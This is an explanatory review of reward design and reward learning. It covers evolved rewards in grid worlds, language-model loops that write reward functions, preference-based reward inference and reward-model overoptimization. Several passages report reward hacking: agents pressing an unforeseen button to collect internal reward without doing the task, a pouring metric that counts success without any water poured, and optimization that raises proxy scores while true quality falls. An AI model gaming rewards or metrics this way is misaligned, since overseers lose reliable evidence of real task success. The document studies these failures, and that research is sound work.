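Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for internal rewards in small grid worlds with keys and doors. The candidates could reward four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door. After 1,560 training runs on two tasks, Metoyer tested the selected rewards on a third task with several doors. The score is the success rate averaged over training, and each reward had 20 runs:

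| Reward added to the task reward | Average success | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 | 0 |
| Found by random search | 0.298 | 0 |
| Found by an evolutionary algorithm | 0.457 | 4 |
| Hand-designed, with events chosen for this task | 0.768 | 20 |

The search evolved a reward that carried over to a new task, but a reward designed by a person who knew which key and door mattered did much better. On another task, the hand-designed reward used the general events and did worse than the evolved one.

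### A better guide to a fixed target

Metoyer then gave agents with the evolved reward a button that had not existed during the search. Under this reward, each of the four events satisfies a need, and the agent earns points whenever a need falls. Pressing the button set all the needs to zero. At the start of an episode, this earned the agent 0.64 points, the most internal reward it could collect in the whole episode. The agent could therefore collect the full amount without touching a key or a door. Average success on one of the original tasks fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents achieved in separate runs with the task reward alone.

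None of the test environments had the button, so the search did not select against rewards with this weakness. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search, though this would help only with exploits that somebody has thought of.

The task metric in this experiment was sound, so an agent that pressed the button instead of solving the task scored badly on it. More searching with the button present could have corrected the reward. But more searching makes the reward worse when the metric is wrong. For example, if the success check in Cheng and colleagues' household tasks had a loophole, the proposer would earn more for formulas that taught models to exploit it.

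Bratman and colleagues state that the optimal reward problem assumes the designer already knows the objective. They contrast this with methods that infer the objective from a person's behaviour or answers. Engineers could combine the two by fitting a reward model to people's choices and using it as the metric for the search. The search would then help the agent score higher on the reward model, even where the model is wrong. People would therefore still have to give feedback throughout, as Leike and colleagues recommended.

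## Language models that write and test reward functions

The language model in Cheng and colleagues' search could only combine four scores that the researchers had prepared, but a model that writes code can also write new scores. Several research groups now have language models write whole reward functions, train agents on them and revise the code based on the results, much as engineers do by hand.

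### The Eureka loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern for this work. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots, such as a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. Their loop has six steps:

1. The model receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines its variables, such as the positions of the object and the fingertips.
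2. It writes 16 reward functions in Python. Some of them may not run, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 did.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate agent on each working function.
4. A task metric, such as whether the object reached its target, scores each trained agent, and the program picks the function whose agent scored highest.
5. The program sends that function back to the model, with a report that lists the value of each term in the reward at several points during training.
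6. The model writes 16 revised versions, and the program returns to step 3.

After five rounds, the program returns the best function it has found. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times for each task, so one task could take up to 400 training runs. The search is another instance of the optimal reward problem, with computer programs as the candidate reward functions.

The report in step 5 shows the model which parts of its reward had an effect. For example, if a term barely changes during training, the agent is not learning from it, and the model can rescale or replace it. When the researchers included only the task metric in the report, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

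In one of their examples, the model's first reward for turning an object added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand earned more by moving away. A revision replaced this with a term that grows as the fingertip gets closer. It also penalized spinning the object faster than 0.5 units, but the penalty is largest just above that limit. At a speed of 0.6 the hand loses about 0.12 points, and at 1.5 it loses about 0.001. A person reading the code could spot this, but the loop never compares a term with its purpose. It selects functions only by how well the trained agents score.

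### How the rewards compared with those of experts

Ma and colleagues tested the loop on 29 tasks with 10 robot bodies, including a drone, several walking robots and pairs of hands. The researchers who built the tasks had written a reward for each one. The loop's rewards matched or beat these expert rewards on 24 tasks (83%), with an average normalized improvement of 52%.

The learning algorithm's settings suited the expert rewards, which put the loop at a disadvantage. But the loop also had an advantage, because it made hundreds of attempts and chose its rewards by the same metric that the researchers then used for the comparison. The experiment does not show how well the experts would have done with as many training runs.

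Most of the winning rewards had little in common with the expert ones, and a few correlated negatively with them. When the researchers started the search from an expert's reward, the result beat both the expert's reward and the model's own on every task they tried. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. Booth and colleagues' participants had the same difficulty, even though they had only two variables to combine.

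### Keeping a record of earlier attempts

In the original loop, the model receives only the best function from the previous round. If that round went badly, the next round starts from a function worse than one the program has already found. Two methods from 2026 keep more of the history.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, store every reward function in a tree, where each branch is a series of revisions. The program chooses which function to revise by balancing two things: how good the results on a branch have been, and how rarely it has tried that branch. This is Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method for choosing among long sequences of decisions. The model then receives one of five instructions:

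- Change the structure of the function.
- Change its numbers.
- Combine it with high-scoring functions from elsewhere in the tree.
- Study the revisions that led to it and continue from there.
- Write something unlike the functions already in the tree.

Early in the search on a hard task, nearly every function scores zero and the scores give little guidance, so the program also uses the model's estimate of how closely a reward matches the way an expert would do the task. It gives this estimate less weight as the search goes on.

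In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the five best reward functions found so far and give the language model three roles. The Explorer writes unusual functions, the Guardian makes cautious repairs to the best one, and the Evolver combines two good ones. The Explorer writes 12 of the 16 functions in the second round and none in the fifth.

Most of the Explorer's ideas are poor. On a task in which a robot hand turns an object, its rewards led to an average score of 4.9, compared with 18.8 for the Guardian's. But when two hands had to lift a pot, the first round produced no working reward function to repair, and the Explorer then found one that worked.

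Both studies report scores on a scale where 0 is the result of training directly on the task metric and 1 is the result of training on the expert's reward. The last column below leaves out one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet:

| Tests | Method | Average score | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks, GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Six tasks, Qwen3-Max | Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
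| | RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| | R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

Policies trained with the expert's reward opened the cabinet only 11% or 12% of the time, so a method that does well on this task gets a very high score. Measured against each study's own baselines, RF-Agent with GPT-4o scored about 11 for opening the cabinet 79% of the time, and R²E scored about 8 for opening it every time. This task accounts for more than half of the highest average score in each study. Without it, the newer methods still do better than Eureka, but by much less.

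RF-Agent had a clearer advantage on some harder two-handed tasks. With a small language model, Eureka reached less than half of the experts' success rate at placing an object in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks. RF-Agent matched the experts or did slightly better.

A language model might also have seen rewards for these well-known tasks in its training data. Gao and colleagues therefore invented two tasks for a four-legged robot. In the first, the robot had to lie on its back, and in the second, it had to run to a checkpoint and return. RF-Agent scored 0.73 out of 1 on the first task and 0.82 on the second, while Eureka scored 0.64 and 0.52.

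### The cost is in the training

The language model costs little compared with the training in these searches. Gao and colleagues spent about $0.32 on model fees for one walking task. Training took an average of 9 hours on four graphics cards for each ordinary task, which had 80 reward functions, and 40 hours for each two-handed task, which had 512.

R²E tested 80 functions per search and needed between 46 minutes and 12 hours per task on four newer graphics cards, plus less than $0.14 in model fees. On a task where two hands take the cap off a pen, Chang and colleagues found that the success rate was 39% with one round of 16 functions, 90% with five rounds and 92% with seven. Using a weaker language model could ruin the search, and on one task with a robot hand it reduced the score from 8.96 to 0.56.

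These searches are practical because thousands of simulated robots can practise at once. The simulator also records the exact position of every object, so a short line of code can check whether an attempt succeeded, whereas a real robot has to rely on its sensors.

### A camera check for a zip tie

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) to build such a check for real robots. In one example, the check had to determine from camera images whether a zip tie was fastened.

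People recorded a few minutes of labelled successes and failures and set targets for precision, recall and speed. Precision is the share of reported successes that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that the check reports.

The agent then wrote a check, ran it on the recordings, studied the mistakes and revised the code. It used SAM3, a model that outlines the objects named in a text prompt, and tried different prompts for the parts of the zip tie. It also cropped the images, removed the background and sped up the program to meet a limit of 150 milliseconds. The finished check looks for the strap passing through the head of the zip tie in two camera views, because a strap lying behind the head could look fastened from a single angle.

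The agent could not train on the evaluation recordings or change how the program calculated its score. But it could study its errors on those recordings, so its final score may partly reflect tuning to them. New lighting or a different kind of zip tie would require new labelled examples.

Xiao and colleagues froze each check before using it to train robots, so the coding agents that improved the robots' behaviour could not make the check easier to pass. For putting pins into holes, the check combined camera images with the depth of the pin and the force on the gripper. Robots trained this way reached a 99% success rate on several tasks, with up to eight retries in each run. The robots cut zip ties but did not fasten them, so these tests did not measure how well the fastening check works as a training reward.

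### Comparing two rewards by how they rank trajectories

Letting an untrained agent practise on patients or on a city in a pandemic would be unacceptable. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, designed rewards for such settings without running any agent. To test their method, they needed to measure how close each resulting reward was to a known target.

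They used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. To calculate it, take a set of trajectories that start in the same state, compute each one's return under both rewards, and check for every pair whether the two rewards agree on which trajectory is better:

$$\text{TAC}=\frac{\text{pairs in agreement}-\text{pairs in disagreement}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

This version of Kendall's rank correlation assumes that there are no ties. The measure ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones.

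Suppose the building manager's true reward for the parcel robot takes away 6 points for a near-miss, while a candidate reward takes away only 1:

| Run | True return | Candidate's return |
|---|---|---|
| A: on time, no near-miss | 10 | 10 |
| B: late, no near-miss | 7 | 7 |
| C: on time, one near-miss | 4 | 9 |
| D: parcel never arrives | 0 | 0 |

Four runs make six pairs. The rewards rank only one pair, B and C, differently, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

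The coefficient counts this as one error, no matter how much the manager wants to avoid near-misses. It also depends on which runs are in the set. Without run C, the two rewards would rank the remaining runs in the same order and the coefficient would be 1.

### Preferences between imagined trajectories

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a method called EARS, which has two stages. In the first, a language model plays both sides of a structured conversation between a person with an interest in the outcome and a facilitator who draws out that person's goals. The model drops any goal that cannot be measured with the available data and turns the rest into a small set of features, each a short Python function. For pandemic rules, the features might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The model also guesses the lowest and highest total that each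 feature could reach over a whole trajectory.

The second stage finds a weight for each feature. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a trajectory's return depends only on its feature totals. The program can therefore make up a trajectory by picking a random total for each feature within its range. It then presents a choice between two imagined trajectories, such as one with few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and one with more cases under looser rules. The two differ in at most two features, to make the choice easier.

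Imagined trajectories take very little computation to generate, so the program can produce many pairs and request a comparison of the pair on which its current candidate rewards disagree most. It fits the weights to the answers with the Bradley-Terry model or, under the assumption that the answers contain no mistakes, by solving a set of inequalities.

The researchers tested EARS in three of the simulated settings from Pan and colleagues' study: pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway traffic. Each setting had two target rewards. The researchers computed the coefficients on 500 trajectories recorded while an agent trained on the target reward.

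In the first test, the answers came from the target reward, with some random mistakes. After 2,000 answers, EARS reached coefficients of 0.73 and 0.94 for the pandemic, 0.74 and 0.71 for insulin, and 0.90 for one of the traffic targets. It generally needed no more answers than methods that learned from real trajectories. When the researchers replaced the features from the first stage with the simulator's raw variables, the insulin coefficients fell to 0.44 and 0.07.

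This test makes the method look somewhat better than it is. To get answers about imagined trajectories, the researchers had to translate each target reward into the new features, and they fitted that translation to the same 500 trajectories they later used for scoring.

### When detailed instructions are not enough

The second test used written instructions. Gemini 3, a Google language model, either wrote a reward function directly from the instructions or answered EARS's questions based on them. The most detailed instructions came from a model that had seen the code of the target reward, and they included exchange rates between the goals. These are the coefficients for each target with those instructions:

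| Target reward | Model writes the reward | Model answers questions for EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with a political cost | At most 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without the political cost | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, mainly health risks | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, mainly treatment cost | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A coefficient of 0.21 means that two rewards agree on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On three of the six targets, the model that wrote the reward directly scored no higher than 0.21. For the first insulin target, it scored 0.16 with no description of the goals, so the detailed instructions barely helped.

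Judging from the formulas, one possible reason is that a model that writes the whole reward has to guess details missing from its instructions. The two pandemic targets are identical except for a political cost, which applies when the government tightens the rules while few people are ill. The instructions gave an exchange rate for this cost, but described the infection level at which it applied only as "negligible or very low". In the target's code, the threshold is 0.5% of the population. The instructions for the first insulin target mentioned a "non-linear transformation" of blood sugar without giving its numbers.

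### Where EARS did worse

Asking questions did not always help. The researchers also tried more realistic instructions, of the kind a careful official or doctor might write. With these, the model that wrote the reward directly scored 0.27 on the traffic target that balances speed and safe distances, while EARS scored close to zero. On the pandemic target with the political cost, neither method reached 0.5.

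Direct writing also did well when the goal was easy to put into words. For average traffic speed, it scored 0.94 with the realistic instructions and 1.00 with the detailed ones, while EARS scored 0.90 even when its answers came from the target reward. For the cost of insulin treatment, direct writing scored 0.79 and 0.84, against 0.71 for EARS with 2,000 answers from the target reward. Each result is an average of only three runs, so chance could explain some of these gaps. EARS also needs far more calls to the language model, which it asks each question three times before taking the majority answer.

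No people answered questions in these tests, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that people may struggle to judge trajectories that could never happen. The researchers also did not train any agents on the finished rewards, because training in these settings is expensive. A high coefficient shows that a reward ranks ordinary trajectories well, but that agreement might not hold once an agent is trained on the reward.

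### The problem of the judge

All these methods automate the writing of the reward, but each still needs something to decide which reward is better. People supply at least part of that standard:

| Method | What decides which reward is better | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, RF-Agent, R²E | A task metric | The metric's code and a task description |
| ENPIRE's zip-tie check | Accuracy on labelled recordings, and speed | The labels and the targets |
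| EARS | Preferences between imagined trajectories | The answers, or instructions from which a model answers |

The metric can be cruder than the task. In one of RF-Agent's tasks, two robot hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The metric counts a success when the spout comes within 0.05 units of the bucket, whether or not any water goes in, so an agent could pass by holding the kettle upright in the right place. The simulator represents the water as small balls, so an engineer who noticed the problem could count the balls in the bucket instead.

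Ma and colleagues saw a similar gap with a simulated humanoid that had to run as fast as possible. In one experiment, they replaced the automatic report in their loop with a person's written comments on how the robot moved. The resulting robot ran slightly slower but more steadily. They showed 20 people videos of it alongside a robot trained on the loop's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the slower robot, though a search guided by speed alone would have favoured the other one.

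A language model can take over some of the judging, as it did when it answered EARS's questions, but its instructions in those experiments came from an existing target reward. A real city has no such target, and its residents may disagree about how many weeks of lockdown they would accept to prevent fifty critical cases.

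## Why people's choices do not settle the reward function

Even if a city's residents answered questions about lockdowns for a year, more than one reward function would fit their answers. Better questions can remove some of this ambiguity. The rest depends on how people choose and how their answers are combined, and we cannot determine either from the answers alone. Training then magnifies any remaining error.

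### Two reward functions that fit the same demonstrations

Suppose the building manager steers the parcel robot by remote control to show it how to deliver. At one point she has to choose between the lift and a ramp before she can see whether the lift is crowded. In the first building, half of all lift rides are crowded, and in the second, nine out of ten are. Here are two reward functions, which differ only in how they score the ride:

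| | Dislikes crowds | Likes crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Empty lift | 4 | 0 |
| Crowded lift | 0 | 4 |
| Ramp | 1 | 1 |
| Average for the lift, first building | 2 | 2 |
| Average for the lift, second building | 0.4 | 3.6 |

In the first building, the lift scores higher by the same margin under both functions, so they predict the same demonstrations, however many the manager gives and even if she sometimes makes mistakes. In the second building, the robot goes up the ramp under one function and squeezes into a full lift under the other.

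*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what different kinds of choices fail to determine about the reward function, even when there are infinitely many of them. A reward function is *partially identifiable* if the data narrow it down to a set of functions but not to a single one. This ambiguity is harmless when every function in the set leads to the same behaviour, as with reward functions that differ only by a safe shaping bonus.

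They prove that when the demonstrator follows the exponential choice rule, the set contains every reward function that differs from the true one by a safe shaping bonus, by a transfer of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leaves the action's average reward unchanged (as in the table), or both.

Such transfers become dangerous when the environment changes. Let an empty ride be worth x points and a crowded one 4 − x. The average in the first building is 2 whatever x is, but in the second it is

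$$0.1x + 0.9(4-x) = 3.6 - 0.8x$$

which can be any number at all. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Pick any values for the actions whose consequences differ between two environments. Some reward function gives the actions those values in the second environment and still fits every demonstration from the first. The proof requires a reward that can depend on an action's outcome, and not only on the state and the action.

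As with the wet floors, choices in a second building help narrow down the reward. If the manager always picks the better route and takes the ramp there, then 3.6 − 0.8x must be less than 1, so x is greater than 3.25. Skalse and colleagues also prove that two sources of data together leave less ambiguity than either alone, if each rules out something the other does not. But they find that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment.

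Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations, because the manager can compare an empty ride with a crowded one directly. Her answers are more informative if she occasionally makes mistakes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action is worth 0 points and a risky one is equally likely to win some points or lose 10. The risky action is better if a win is worth 11 points and worse if it is worth 9. Someone who never errs ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, so we cannot tell from those answers which action is better. If people err more often when two options are close in value, we can tell from the rate of mistakes how far apart the options are.

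This works only if people's mistakes follow the assumed formula. Skalse and colleagues assume in all their results that people choose according to the formula the learning system uses.

### Wants and mistakes

Suppose the manager always sends the robot by the slow route. She may dislike near-misses and plan well, or she may love near-misses and plan so badly that she always picks the route she would enjoy least. Both explanations predict the same choices in every building, so we cannot tell which is correct by watching her choose in a different one.

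Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and all their biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to work out both parts. For every planner there is an opposite one, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. It follows that

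$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

At least four explanations therefore fit the manager's behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Plans sensibly | Dislikes near-misses |
| Always does the opposite of what is sensible | Likes near-misses |
| Does the same thing whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 point for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |

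When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the first row into the second takes little more than two minus signs, so the two explanations are almost equally simple.

The explanations in the last two rows are even simpler. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the manager's policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two contain the policy and very little else, so they are close to the simplest possible.

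A realistic explanation of a person's choices probably needs a longer program because it has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment, people offered more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the realistic explanation needs a longer program, but they do not prove it. Their formal results also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest.

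Nobody seriously believes that the manager does the opposite of what she wants, but the exponential choice rule allows it, because changing the sign of both the reward and β leaves every probability the same. Engineers rule it out with the modest assumption that β is positive, which means that people pick better options more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this *normative*, because they concern what counts as rational and no observation of behaviour can establish them. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about when somebody else has made a mistake.

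However, assuming that β is positive does not distinguish habits and biases from preferences. If the manager sends the robot the slow way because she has forgotten about the fast one, a system using the exponential rule still infers that she prefers the slow way, with more confidence each time she does it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a more flexible approach, in which a system first assumes that people are roughly rational and then adjusts its model of their planning to fit systematic errors.

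Knowing how a person reached a decision can also help show what they want. In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong hand at poker and stays in against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are even better. She makes the same decision either way, but in the first case she reasons from her cards and in the second from Bob's behaviour. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see which she did, although they would have to trust that a variable named after Bob's behaviour really measured it. If Alice is human, an observer could watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but would again need assumptions about what a sensible person does.

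### What people judge when they compare two clips

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare clips by the total reward in each. Knox and colleagues question this with an example of two driving clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car is already heading for the wall but escapes with a scrape. If the reward is −100 for a crash and −1 for a scrape, the first clip has the higher total, although most people would surely say that the second shows better driving.

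Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, the amount by which the decisions in it fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

$$\text{regret} = V^{*}(s_0) - \big(r_0 + r_1 + \cdots + r_{T-1} + V^{*}(s_T)\big)$$

where V* is the return that the best policy could still get from a given state, s₀ is the first state of the clip and s_T the last.

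| Clip | Best possible return at the start | Reward in the clip | Best possible return at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

To test which formula describes people better, the researchers built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 per step, depending on the road surface. The grid also had coins and roadblocks. Participants recruited online learned the rules, with points presented as dollars, and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

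They measured how well each formula predicted choices it had not been fitted to. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, while the summed-reward formula had a loss of 0.62 and the regret formula 0.57. This means the summed-reward formula typically gave the option a person chose a probability of about 54%, and the regret formula about 57%. The regret formula was better, but neither predicted individual choices well.

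With 18 to 90 choices, a reward learned with the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than one learned with the summed-reward formula, but with 181 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward formula, though. Without those pairs, a van trained on the reward it produced did worse than one moving at random.

One cause of such failures is that comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step until the robot reaches a desk. Adding 2 points to every step raises the total of every three-step clip by 6, so the summed-reward formula predicts the same choices. But the robot now earns 1 point per step for as long as it stays away from the desk. Engineers can prevent this by making every run the same length. This fix is unnecessary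 with the regret formula, because the added constant changes which actions are best and therefore which choices the formula predicts. Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited choices always identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that if people judge by regret but the system assumes they judge by summed reward, the fitted function is the *advantage* rather than a reward. The advantage measures how far each action falls short of the best one available, so it depends on the layout of the building. A robot that learned to avoid the ramp because the lift was quicker would keep avoiding it in a building where the ramp is quicker.

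The regret formula also relies on people recognizing the best action. People with false beliefs may fail to do so, as in Marklund and Van Roy's treasure example. The participants in the delivery study were better able to recognize the best action because they had just learned the rules of a small game.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Someone who has just joined a film service may watch comedies, documentaries and thrillers before discovering that they like thrillers best. A system that treats every early choice as a considered preference will misjudge what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, 2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much the person enjoyed each one.

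They first assume only that the person learns well enough to have *no regret*, meaning that the average loss from not having chosen the best option from the start shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find the best option by always predicting that the person's latest choice is their favourite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person loses at most 100 points in total over 10,000 choices, an observer who follows this rule loses at most 101.

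The observer cannot learn anything else for certain. If the person watches only thrillers, they may dislike everything else, or they may enjoy all films equally and never have had a reason to switch. Both possibilities satisfy the assumption, so any guess about how much they like comedies could be badly wrong, however long the observer watches. The error would matter once the service ran out of thrillers and had to offer other films.

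The observer does better when the person keeps making some mistakes. In the second model, the person always applies the exponential choice rule to estimates of their own enjoyment, which become more accurate over time. The observer infers the person's preferences from how often they pick each option. With β = 1, someone who picks thrillers twice as often as comedies likes them about 0.69 points more, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the person's own errors do. The guarantee applies only once the person has tried every option, and it is weak for options they rarely choose.

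These are theorems about idealized learners, and the study did not test them on people. They suggest that it is better to ask people to choose between options they would not normally pick, because watching an expert choose freely reveals little beyond the expert's favourite.

### When people disagree

A reward model for a chatbot usually combines comparisons from many paid workers. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace this practice to control engineering, where a designer could state clearly what success meant. They argue that the method fits less well when developers reduce many people's desires to a single function. They also wrote that developers had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, so outsiders could not easily see whose values the models contained.

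A small calculation shows how the blending can go wrong. Suppose 70% of the office staff mildly prefer the robot's fast route, by 1 point, and the other 30% have poor eyesight and strongly prefer the slow route, by 6 points. Everyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and everyone answers the same number of questions.

| Group | Share of answers | Value of fast route compared with slow | How often they pick the fast route |
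|---|---|---|---|
| Most staff | 70% | +1 | 73% |
| Staff with poor eyesight | 30% | −6 | 0.2% |
| Average of the two groups | | −1.1 | 51.2% |

A single reward model is fitted only to the overall choice rate, and people pick the fast route 51.2% of the time. The fitted difference is ln(0.512/0.488), or about +0.05 points, which slightly favours the fast route. Averaging the two groups' actual preferences gives −1.1 points, which clearly favours the slow route. The fitted model misses most of the strength of the minority's preference because nobody can pick an option more than 100% of the time.

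The outcome also depends on who happens to answer. If the staff with poor eyesight supplied 40% of the answers instead of 30%, the fitted difference would be about −0.24 and the robot would take the slow route, even though nobody in the company had decided how much weight each group should get.

Developers can avoid such accidents by recording who gave each answer, fitting a separate reward for each person or group, and then choosing openly how to combine them. That choice is political. Developers who average the rewards assume that a point of reward is worth the same for each person, while those who use a majority vote ignore how strongly people feel. In a private chat, giving each user a personal model avoids the need to combine rewards, but Lambert and colleagues note that it raises the question of which values a developer should be willing to build in. Personal models also don't help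 with a robot that everyone in a building has to share.

### What training does with the error that remains

A reward model can predict most choices correctly and still be a poor target, because training favors the answers the model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

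They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. To measure how far each method had moved the language model from its starting point, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

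$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (this β has nothing to do with the one in the choice rule). Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 as an illustration. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. It then falls and is back to zero at d = 5. All the while, the proxy's own score keeps rising.

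The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies led to better gold scores, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from the training because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller model's, and it exploited the proxy no more. The researchers compared only two sizes, so this is weak evidence against the worry that more capable models exploit a reward more.

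Random errors in the proxy would not explain the decline. Suppose an answer's proxy score is its true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer whose proxy score is 2 points above average will then have a true score 1 point above average, on average. The true score rises half as much as the proxy score, so more optimization never lowers it on average. Since the gold score did fall, the errors must have had some other pattern, such as a flaw that becomes serious only in unusual answers.

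Methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they could not find a neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

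$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

The reasoning treats choosing an answer as picking the best of many random draws. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of N answers exceeds the average by at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the others, so the gain cannot exceed the gain from picking the best of 2M. Moving the language model further than log M therefore doesn't improve its answers and gives it more room to exploit the proxy.

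Because of the logarithm, the ceiling rises slowly as the number of comparisons grows. To raise it by about 41%, a developer has to square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of the logarithm explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score when the labels were free of noise, and about 95% or 96% when random mistakes had changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The researchers picked or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model. The theory also assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others.

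In these experiments and those of Gao and colleagues, a single consistent model supplied all the labels. The curves therefore don't show the effects of wrong assumptions about how people choose, or of disagreement between people. Even at the top of its curve, a reward model trained on real choices could represent a blend of people's preferences that none of them wanted.

### Larger, reasoning and combined reward models

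Aouad and colleagues tested reward models of three sizes. Larger models raise the peak, but the same formula fitted all three sizes, so greater size did not remove the limit set by the number of comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that using a stronger judge did not make up for poor rubrics.

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they give a score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that better reasoning does not necessarily make a reward model more robust when another model is trained against it. A reward model can reason well about which of two ordinary answers is better and still have a weakness that only optimization would expose.

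Combining several reward models has better support. A developer can train three models on different samples of the choices and use the lowest of their scores. If they score an answer 8, 7 and 2, its reward is 2, so the language model gains little from an answer that only two of them overrate. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) cites two studies in which such ensembles reduced reward hacking. But if people tend to prefer longer answers, all three models will learn to reward padding, and even the lowest score for a padded answer will be high.

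The same paper proposes a reward model that compresses each answer into a short internal description to remove details unrelated to people's preferences. Descriptions that lie far from the usual range are a warning sign of reward hacking.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* says that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model can significantly reduce reward hacking but restricts what the model can learn. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

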